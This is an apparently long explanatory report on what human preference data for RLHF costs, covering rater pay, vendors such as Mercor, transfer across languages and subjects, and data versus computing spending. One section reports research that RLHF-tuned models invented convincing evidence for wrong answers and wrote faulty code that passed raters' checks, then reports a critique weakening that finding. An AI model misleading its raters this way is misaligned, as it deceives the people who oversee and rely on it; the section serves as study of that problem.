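|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, reused for every model | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Half a batch for each later model | $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| A full batch for each model | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| A full batch, 20% dearer each time | $150,000 | $180,000 | $216,000 | $259,200 | $805,200 |

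In the third row, the cost quadruples even though no model needs more comparisons than the one before and the price stays the same. If the developer also spends $50,000 on reusable instructions and a reusable interface, the total rises from $200,000 to $650,000, slightly more than threefold. Most developers would need several rounds for each model. With 14 rounds per model, as for Llama 2, four models would cost $8.4 million.

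The annual bill therefore depends more directly on how often a developer releases models than on how large they are. A developer that goes from one release a year to four will spend four times as much on comparisons if it buys a full batch for each release.

Reuse would save even more than the table suggests. If old comparisons kept their full value, the developer in the third row would have 400,000 by the fourth model. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 100,000 to 400,000 adds only about a quarter as much improvement as going from 1,000 to 100,000, so the developer would soon have little reason to buy more.

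How often a batch needs replacing is uncertain. Lambert writes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", although early reports on Claude and Llama 2 describe several rounds of collection. A minor update may be similar enough to its predecessor to reuse most of its data, but a model with a new base probably isn't. Adding to an older collection, as in the second row, seems reasonable for minor updates.

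### Why better answers are harder to judge

As Llama 2's answers improved, raters found it harder to choose between them. *Llama 2* reports that over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated almost equal rose sharply and the share with a clearly better answer fell. The conversations also got longer, partly because Meta deliberately collected more with several turns, so raters had more to read for each comparison.

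Majority voting is expensive when two answers are close in quality. In the earlier example, a majority of three raters was right 93% of the time. If the answers are so close that each rater picks the better one only 60% of the time, matching that reliability takes about 53 raters. At $1.50 per judgement, the cost of one pair rises from $4.50 to about $80.

A developer rarely needs to pay this, since choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good answers does little harm. It can discard the close pairs, as Anthropic did with the weakest preferences in 2022. But it still has to pay raters for the discarded pairs, so if half of all pairs are too close to use, each usable comparison costs twice as much. The more serious problem is that raters sometimes miss a mistake, which can make a pair look close, or even clear, when it isn't.

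Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to notice. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer. Another ten students with programming experience judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF.

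After RLHF, the answers were barely more correct, but people approved them more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Among programmers, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The tuned model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

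The programmers made more mistakes on the tuned model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote a few more tests. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so even someone who was always wrong could earn $30 an hour, well above the $20 assumed earlier. Even at this higher rate, careful judgement was unreliable.

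The experiment has a serious flaw, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the language model had received only the beginning of each story during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen's team replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Those judges, however, had other sources of information.

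Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer improved its reward at the expense of correct answers. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not improve its reward at the expense of correct answers. Shortening the stories therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but the original result also depended on other details of the experiment.

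This re-analysis greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It did not repeat the human part of the study, so it doesn't show how well raters would spot the corrected model's mistakes. The original judgements still show that people with a few minutes per answer accept many well-argued falsehoods. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters with different levels of skill, so their results can't show how much a specialist would help.

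*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a separate study, is consistent with the original result. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for instance, weasel words increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. The study measured how models phrase their answers rather than whether people can spot the wrong ones, so it isn't a replication, but it suggests that higher ratings are weak evidence of more truthful answers.

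The sensible response is to give raters more time, better tools or help from a subject expert, all of which raise the price of a comparison. Suppose that comparing two responses from a stronger model takes six minutes instead of three, and that half the pairs are too close to use. At the same hourly pay and overhead, 100,000 usable comparisons would cost $600,000 instead of $150,000, even if the stronger model needed no more comparisons than the weaker one.

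## What each further language, subject and user group adds

A chatbot that serves more people needs more kinds of judgement from its raters. A rater who reads only English can't compare two answers in Korean, and a fluent Korean speaker may not know which of two physics derivations is right. Each part of a model's use that needs its own prompts, raters or instructions is a separate segment of the cost. Safety rules also create segments, because the same pair of answers can need opposite labels in different products. For example, a children's tutor and a reference tool for nurses should answer a question about overdoses differently.

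The number of segments grows quickly because each language is multiplied by each subject. English and 13 other languages, each with general questions, science and programming, make 42 segments. Few developers could afford 42 separate collections, so it matters how far comparisons from one segment improve the model in another, an effect called transfer.

### The bill as a sum over segments

total cost = S + Σ [F + N × (1 − t) × c]

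S stands for the fixed costs that all segments share, such as the interface. Σ means that the bracketed term is summed over all segments. For each segment, F is its own fixed cost, N the number of comparisons it would need without transfer, t the share of those comparisons that transfer replaces, and c the price of one comparison.

Suppose the interface costs $20,000, and each segment needs $30,000 for instructions, recruitment and training, plus 20,000 comparisons at the earlier price of $1.50 each. If preference data transfers between segments, the first segment still needs all 20,000 comparisons because the others rely on them.

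| What the developer buys | Comparisons | Fixed costs | Pay and overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Ten segments, no transfer | 200,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 | $620,000 |
| Ten segments, half the need in nine met by transfer | 110,000 | $320,000 | $165,000 | $485,000 |

Transfer removes 45% of the comparisons but only 22% of the cost, because the developer still has to recruit and instruct ten groups of raters. Halving the comparisons in one segment saves $15,000, while skipping the segment saves $60,000. Transfer saves more when comparisons are expensive. If they cost $15 each, as they might with specialist raters, the same transfer cuts the total by 41%, from $3.32 million to $1.97 million. It also saves more when the developer buys new comparisons for each model but reuses the instructions.

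### How Nvidia divided one dataset

Wang and colleagues split HelpSteer3-Preference, a public Nvidia dataset, into four parts, one of which covers STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

| Part | Pairs | Extra requirement for raters | Vendor | Largest groups of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI | US 57%, UK 17% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | US 59%, UK 17% |
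| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | US 25%, India 20% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | China 13%, South Korea 7% |

All four parts used three to five raters per pair and the same filters for disagreement. The instructions differed in places. For example, multilingual raters had to penalise answers in the wrong language. The price per comparison probably differed too, because Scale AI sets pay by project, skills and local living costs.

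Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, or about 2,400 pairs, while Indonesian makes up 2.1%, or about 170. If recruiting and training raters cost $5,000 per language, that would add about $2 to each Chinese pair and $30 to each Indonesian one. A language with few pairs can therefore be expensive per pair even where wages are low.

The dataset also has no pairs that combine its specialities, such as programming questions in Korean. It has 16 segments, three in English and one in each of 13 other languages. Covering all three English categories in every language would take 42. Raters skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so a developer that wants its model to handle these needs another source of data.

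Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer clearly better, while ratings from Translated, the second vendor, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from older conversations, were easier. Either way, Nvidia probably got fewer usable pairs for its money in the multilingual part, because it didn't train on ties.

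### Transfer between languages

Reward models transfer well between widely spoken languages. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human judgements of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each one to choose the best of several summaries in each of the other five languages. On average across these 30 combinations, an AI rater preferred the chosen summary to the ordinary model's in 58.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. Machine-translating the training data and building a new reward model for each language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

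In a smaller check, human raters agreed with the general result, and for some language pairs they preferred the tuned model's answers more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained in another language sometimes beat one trained in the same language as the tuned model. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favour certain words in its own language, a bias that a model writing in another language has little chance to exploit. But their evidence for this is thin, because word choice explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't.

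Transfer left some costs in the new language. The models had first learned from example summaries in that language, and machine-translated examples worked substantially worse when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers. The team tested only languages with plenty of available text and expects less transfer on tasks that depend on culture.

A fixed number of comparisons may improve a model more in other languages if they are spread over several languages than if they are all in English. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tuned Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that covers 23 languages, on 50,000 pairs of answers. When all the pairs were in English, the tuned model won 46.3% of contests with the original in other languages and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. When the 50,000 pairs were spread over five languages, it won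 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the 18 languages not used in the tuning.

Spreading the same 50,000 pairs across all 23 languages brought no further gain on average. Raising the total to 230,000 pairs also brought no further average gain with reinforcement learning, though it did help with DPO. Five languages with 10,000 pairs each therefore look like a much better purchase than 50,000 pairs in English. In the worked example, the four extra languages would add $120,000 in fixed costs, more than the $75,000 cost of the comparisons themselves.

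In these experiments, however, a reward model rather than people labelled the pairs. Outside English, one of the two answers was always a machine translation, which lost 91% of the time. Much of what Aya learned may have been how to avoid sounding translated. That is useful, but the results provide little evidence about whether speakers of different languages want the same things from a chatbot.

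The newest results suggest that a developer can start in a new language with very few comparisons. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a starting model to adapt quickly. Their method trains the model briefly on a few comparisons in one language, tests the adjusted model on other comparisons in that language, and then changes the starting model so that the next adjustment works better. After repeating this across several languages, they adapted the model to a new language with only 100 comparisons. Win rates rose by up to 33.4% over the standard methods.

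The choice of source languages hardly mattered. For French, training on Romance languages worked no better than training on groups such as Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. But the advantage often shrank when more data was available. The table shows how often the tuned versions of BLOOM, a model with 7.1 billion parameters, beat the original.

| Training before the new language | Comparisons in the new language | French | Catalan | Romanian |
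|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 64.9% | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 8,000 | 65.2% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| None | 40,000 | 67.4% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 40,000 | 71.4% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary training on several languages | 40,000 | 73.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |

With 8,000 comparisons, the method came within 2.3 points of what standard training achieved with 40,000. The worked example's assumption that transfer meets half the need therefore looks cautious. But with 40,000 comparisons, ordinary training on several languages did best in all three cases, so the method is mainly useful where data is scarce.

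I would not rely on these savings for human preferences yet. Lin and colleagues took most of their data from Okapi. According to Dang and colleagues, ChatGPT ranked the answers in that collection after they were translated back into English. The same AI rater, working in English, therefore supplied the preferences for every language, which makes transfer look easier than it would be between populations of real people. A reward model trained on the same collection also judged the results.

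Other recent methods try to avoid a full round of human comparisons in each language. *CroCo* uses a reward model to score the model's own answers, so it needs no new human preferences for each language. *CAPO* (2025) trains on a small set of corrected machine translations per language and reports that the model identifies the preferred answer 16% to 33% more accurately. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains on matching pairs in English and the target language, so that the English preferences guide those in the target language. All three could reduce the number of human comparisons, but a developer would still need fluent speakers to check the answers.

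### Transfer between subjects

Subjects are harder to separate than languages because a rater's instructions can matter more than the topic. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and used two public tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, to measure how often each model scored the better answer higher. Both tests include programming.

| Training data | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, all | JudgeBench, code |
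|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| STEM | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 71.4% |

The reward model trained only on code did worse at judging code than the one trained only on STEM. Wang and colleagues think this is because both tests measure only whether a program works, while Nvidia had told its raters to consider comments and style as well. Buying more comparisons from programmers would not fix this if the instructions stayed the same. A developer should therefore check which qualities its existing comparisons favor before it pays for a new segment.

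Adding a segment can also make a reward model worse. When Wang and colleagues added the multilingual pairs to the three English parts, accuracy fell on both tests. The English reward model was much more sensitive to length, losing 24.8 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the longer one, compared with 6.4 points for the multilingual model. Combining the two sets seems to have mixed two standards. Reward models that write a critique before giving a score handled the combined data better, but they need over 100 times as much computing per judgement.

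High test accuracy didn't guarantee useful transfer either. The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score, but tuning a model with it raised that model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, only from 62.4 to 69.8. Tuning with the English reward model raised it to 87.0. The AI rater used for Arena Hard may score longer answers higher, which would exaggerate the gap, but a developer should still test transfer by tuning a model before cancelling data collection.

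### When groups of users disagree

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users belong to one group, 70% of whom prefer answer A, while 90% of the other users prefer answer B. Overall, 58% of users prefer A. A reward model trained on the combined choices will score A higher for everyone, including the minority, who mostly prefer B. If three raters are drawn at random, there is a 51% chance that none of them comes from the minority. Even with more randomly chosen raters, the average would not show that the two groups disagree.

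Ordinary quality checks can make this worse. Nvidia discarded outlying judgements and disputed pairs, which is reasonable if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it also removes dissenting views and the questions that divide people most. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is the wrong test when they represent a population, because we shouldn't expect a diverse population to agree. Developers could instead record the share of people who chose each answer, or give groups separate weights.

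Where the raters live also matters. In the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, 85% of raters were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 2.8% were in India. These raters may be suitable for judging whether an English answer is clear, but they are a poor sample of the world's English speakers on questions about religion or family life.

Representing each group properly is expensive. To estimate the share of a group that prefers one answer to another to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² = 96 raters from that group. Ten groups therefore require 960 judgements per pair of answers. At $1.50 each, these cost $1,440, compared with $4.50 for three raters. Random recruitment costs more if a group is small. Finding 96 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population requires recruiting about 1,920 raters.

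Transfer helps least between user groups. Where two groups want opposite answers, training on one group's comparisons makes the reward model less accurate for the other, so t in the formula is negative. A single reward model could still serve both if it responded to preferences that users state in their prompts. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with 1,097 examples from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. It points out that most existing tests assume one universal preference, so a good score on them doesn't show that a reward model works for different kinds of users.

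A developer doesn't need 960 raters to judge whether a program runs. Coyne recommends dividing annotation by the type of judgement, which would let a developer use representative panels only for questions on which people disagree. Putting 200 such questions to ten groups would cost $288,000 before fixed costs. The developer could then write the results into its instructions and have a few ordinary raters apply them to thousands of other pairs.

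## What specialist raters are paid and what developers spend

Specialist raters cost several times as much per hour as generalists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for AI developers, puts its average pay at $111 an hour. Dagens PS reports that the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites. At $111 an hour, the three-minute judgement that cost $1.50 in the earlier example costs $8.33.

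Press reports tend to quote the highest rate in an advertisement, which is a poor guide to what most specialists earn and a worse one to what a developer spends.

### Advertised rates

The highest rate in recent reporting is $400 an hour. Recruiters offered it to a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS, which cites Bloomberg. Most offers are far lower. The table adds rates from Dagens PS and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a January 2026 article about Mercor's contractors.

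| Profession | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Physician, at Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance expert, at Mercor | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, at Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Poet, at Mercor | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
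| Video editor, at Mercor | Up to $45 | Mint |

The attorney's $400 is more than two and a half times the top of Mercor's range for lawyers. It may apply to only a few vacancies in one narrow field, so budgeting for legal raters at that price would be a mistake.

Pay varies about as much by platform as by profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates the median rate advertised on the public job board of each platform it tracks. The next table shows the highest and lowest of these medians for the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

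| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

Part of each gap probably comes from geography, because some platforms hire mainly where wages are low. But large gaps remain among vacancies open to US residents. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in the combined category of law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. These medians may describe different jobs, since one platform could be hiring surgeons and the other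 bookkeepers.

These are a job board's own figures, and they count vacancies rather than hours worked. A platform that advertises only one job, at $300, has a median of $300 even if the work lasts a single afternoon. Even so, a developer learns little about the market price from a single quote for an hour of a doctor's time.

### What raters take home

Mercor's average of $111 comes from its own page for experts. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has given a figure of around $125, and *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, cites an older average of more than $85. The sources don't specify whether these figures are averages over hours, people or projects.

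The average Mercor contractor seems to work few hours. The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper republished. That is about $133 a person per day, or $930 a week, which takes a little over eight hours to earn at $111 an hour. Training AI is therefore a side job for most of these people. Dagens PS cites Arshom Foroutan, a doctor whose rate at Mercor matches his pay as a physician and who could double his income by training AI full time.

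The work can also run out without warning. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert who had been billing 20 hours a week on a leading AI developer's project. The client then cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. In her last two weeks, she billed three hours and spent many more, unpaid, refreshing her screen for tasks. If a rater paid $111 an hour waits one unpaid hour for every two she bills, she effectively earns $74 an hour.

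In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement of legal claims that included unpaid queue time. The gap between advertised and actual pay can be even wider for the lowest-paid work. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, as relayed by Dagens PS, reported that one company advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

### Why specialists cost so much

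Doctors can earn a good living from patients, so a vendor has to offer them close to their normal pay. This explanation fits Foroutan's rate and that of Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer whose assignments start at about $80 an hour. It explains the $150 for poets less well, since few poets could earn that much elsewhere. But a vendor that needs only a few accomplished poets for a short project can afford to pay them well.

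Irregular work should push rates up further. A developer pays a salaried employee through quiet weeks but pays a contractor only for finished work, so the contractor bears the risk that a project ends early. People with other sources of income will usually want a higher rate in return. Hiring a contractor can still be cheaper for a developer that needs a cardiologist for only 40 hours.

Vendors also have to check that people are who they claim to be. At Mercor, an AI interviewer questions applicants on video, and successful ones install time-tracking software. The company told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique model outputs they were supposed to judge themselves. Sacra cites reports in Forbes of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors on Mercor's network.

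Suppose that screening costs $20 an applicant and the vendor hires one applicant in 50. Screening then costs $1,000 per hire, which adds $10 an hour if the person works 100 hours and $100 an hour if they leave after ten. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its talent pool, according to Bianet, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's figures of more than 300,000 people in the pool and over 100,000 hired. Perhaps the company counts applications to individual jobs, in which case the rate is a poor measure of how selective it is overall.

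Foody says that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He benefits from saying so, because a shortage attracts investors and applicants. The shortage also depends on pay, since many more doctors would sign up at $1,000 an hour. The communications expert's experience shows that some projects have too many people and too few tasks. The two accounts may both be accurate, because communications experts are easier to find than physicians in a particular specialty with free evenings. Rival recruiters also put upward pressure on pay. LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace for this work at up to $150 an hour.

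Better models can make expert-written problems more expensive even when the hourly rate stays the same, because a developer that wants only problems its model fails still has to pay for the ones that turn out too easy. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he believes no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS describes him entering them into the latest ChatGPT and seeing an answer half an hour later.

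### Where a developer's money goes

Mercor has the most detailed public record of any vendor because reporters have seen some of its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors. The half-year total was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year.

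Contractors receive about two thirds of this money, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, puts the share at 60% to 70%. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

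If contractors' pay makes up nearly all of those direct costs, customers paid $1.37 for each dollar that raters received in 2025 and $1.49 by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figure is close to the overhead multiplier of 1.5 assumed in the earlier examples, but it leaves out the developer's own checking and discarded work, so the full multiplier is probably higher. At a multiplier of 1.5, a rater who earns $111 an hour costs the developer about $167 an hour.

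Mercor has to cover its other expenses from the remaining third. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that it employs around 400 people full time and that, according to Foody, it spends three times as much on inference (the computing needed to run AI models) as on their salaries. So a good deal of what developers pay for human expertise goes to computing.

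Mercor reportedly expects its gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If it achieved this only by charging more for the same work, customers would pay $2.27 for each dollar of raters' pay by 2030. An hour of the same rater's time would cost them about 50% more than in mid-2026, even if the rater got no raise. But margins could also grow if Mercor sells more products that need less human labour. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated workplaces for training models. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about future prices.

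About 91% of the first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and The Information notes the risk to the business if one of them switches to a rival. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March 2026, but by Foody's account Mercor's annualised revenue still rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months.

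Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is well above actual sales when a company is growing quickly. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, but it took in $614 million in the first half of that year.

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody put gross sales at $250 million for the latest month, or $3 billion annualised, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). If Mercor keeps a third of that, investors valued it at about 20 times what it retains in a year. They must expect much higher sales or much better margins, neither of which would require a higher price per judgement.

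Mercor is also looking for customers beyond the large American developers. It plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win over Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and much of the rest to come from start-ups and large businesses that want to test or train models for their own use. As that happens, Mercor's revenue will become a poorer guide to what developers of general-purpose models spend.

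### Whether the cost is rising

People who say that human feedback is getting more expensive may mean that pay for the same work has risen, that developers are hiring higher-paid raters, or that total spending has risen. The evidence is much better for the rise in total spending than for the other two.

Mercor's rates for physicians are the closest thing to a series for the same work. Mint reported a top rate of $250 for a dermatologist in January 2026, and Dagens PS gave the same top rate for physicians later in the year, which suggests little change. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) gave $200 as the most that Mercor's experts earned in November 2025, but the gap between that and the attorney's $400 a year later is weak evidence of a steeper rise. The $200 was probably never a firm ceiling, since Mint reported $250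 only two months later, and the $400 applies to one kind of lawyer, not to experts in general.

AITraining.jobs recalculates its figures every day, so it could eventually show how they change over time for a given platform, field and country, but four weeks of data is too little to show a trend.

The shift towards more expensive raters is visible but hard to measure. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for research and data work, according to PYMNTS, which gives no earlier share for comparison. Mercor's average hourly pay has risen from more than $85 to between $111 and $125. An average can rise without anyone getting a raise if specialists do a larger share of the work. For example, a vendor that buys 80% of its hours from generalists at $20 and 20% from specialists at $110 pays an average of $38 an hour. If the split becomes half and half, the average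 rises to $65.

Of the three, only total spending has a usable time series, and it covers a single vendor, Mercor. Sacra estimates Mercor's annualised gross revenue as follows.

| Date | Annualised gross revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million |
| End of 2025 | $760 million |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion |

The early figures are uncertain, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend. Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* cites Foody's claim that the company had reached $100 million by early 2025, nearly three times Sacra's estimate for a few months earlier.

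It is less clear how much of this is new spending. Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, but in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it. That gave Meta's competitors good reason to move their business, and Mercor was an obvious alternative. If Mercor's sales hold at $250 million a month until December, it will take in roughly $1.9 billion in 2026, about a fifth of Slator's $9.3 billion estimate for the whole market. There is no comparable series of sales figures for the rest of the market.

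Higher average pay and more hours each explain roughly half of the doubling in Mercor's daily payments to contractors. Sacra's older figures, more than $2 million a day at more than $85 an hour, imply around 23,500 hours a day. The newer figures, $4 million a day at $111 to $125 an hour, imply 32,000 to 36,000. Average pay therefore rose by 31% to 47% and hours by 36% to 53%. Most of these inputs are rounded minimums, and the rise in average pay includes the shift to better-paid professions, so raises for the same work could explain anywhere from none to about half of the increase.

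### The claim that human data costs more than computing

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a blog post by Zhu and Kang, gauges total spending by adding up the estimated 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the combined reported computing cost of training six models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

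The two totals cover different spending. Zhu and Kang say they count only the final training run, and exclude the experiments and abandoned models that came before it, as well as the cost of building data centres. Vendors' revenue includes everything developers bought during the year, including data for experiments and abandoned models. It also includes purchases by developers with no model among the six listed, such as Google, which is a customer of Surge AI.

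Vendor revenue also covers much more than preference data, so the ratio doesn't measure the cost of RLHF. Zhu and Kang don't claim that it does, since they write about human data in general.

A made-up example shows how much these choices change the ratio. Suppose computing for the final runs costs $100 million and human data costs $310 million, a ratio of 3.1. If comparisons account for a third of the human data spending, they cost $103 million, about the same as the computing. If the developers also spend $400 million on computing for experiments and failed runs, and that is counted too, the ratio of comparisons to computing falls to about 0.2.

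Total budgets also suggest that developers spend more on training than on human data. OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). The $19 billion is about twice what all customers together pay for human data in a year, based on estimates from The Verge and Slator. These are forecasts and rough estimates, but they would have to be very wrong for human data to be the larger cost.

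Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold growth largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The figure is unlikely to describe the whole market, because Mercor was far too small to raise the total that much. The Information's 2026 report puts Mercor's gross revenue two years earlier at $10 million, when Scale AI's was $870 million.

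The 88 is more likely some kind of average of the companies' separate growth rates, which gives a tiny firm as much weight as a huge one. If one vendor grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $500 million to $1 billion, their growth averages 51-fold, but their combined revenue only slightly more than doubles.

The same post compares the costs of data and computing for two models. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples in training. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would cost $100 to label by hand, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. At the same rate, the 600 examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

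The result depends almost entirely on the assumed price of $100 per example. That price is reasonable for a difficult task that takes an expert most of an hour, but neither developer disclosed paying it. Zhu and Kang correctly argue that data would still cost more than computing if the price were a tenth of that. A generalist's comparison at $1.50 is cheaper by a factor of 67, though, and 140,000 of those would cost $210,000, less than half of MiniMax's computing bill. The case studies show that expert-written examples can cost far more than a short training run, but they provide little evidence about the cost of comparisons.

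### OpenAI's forecast of lower data costs

OpenAI expected its spending on acquiring training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to internal projections reported by The Information and relayed in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

The forecast is older than PC Gamer's article suggests. Siegler discussed the same projections in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, shortly after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024. He quotes The Information's remark that the $14 billion loss expected for 2026 was nearly triple "this year's expected loss". "This year" must be 2024, because Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports an audited loss of $5.09 billion for that year. The $500 million would have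 been about 6% of the $7.81 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024.

OpenAI has since replaced most of these projections. In 2024 it expected training to cost close to $10 billion in 2026, and a year later it expected up to $19 billion. Its research and development spending reached roughly $19 billion in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that OpenAI's forecast for its 2026 cash burn rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $25 billion in early 2026. These later figures don't separate data from other costs, so the data budget could have risen or fallen. But OpenAI may well have raised it too, given how much it raised its other cost forecasts.

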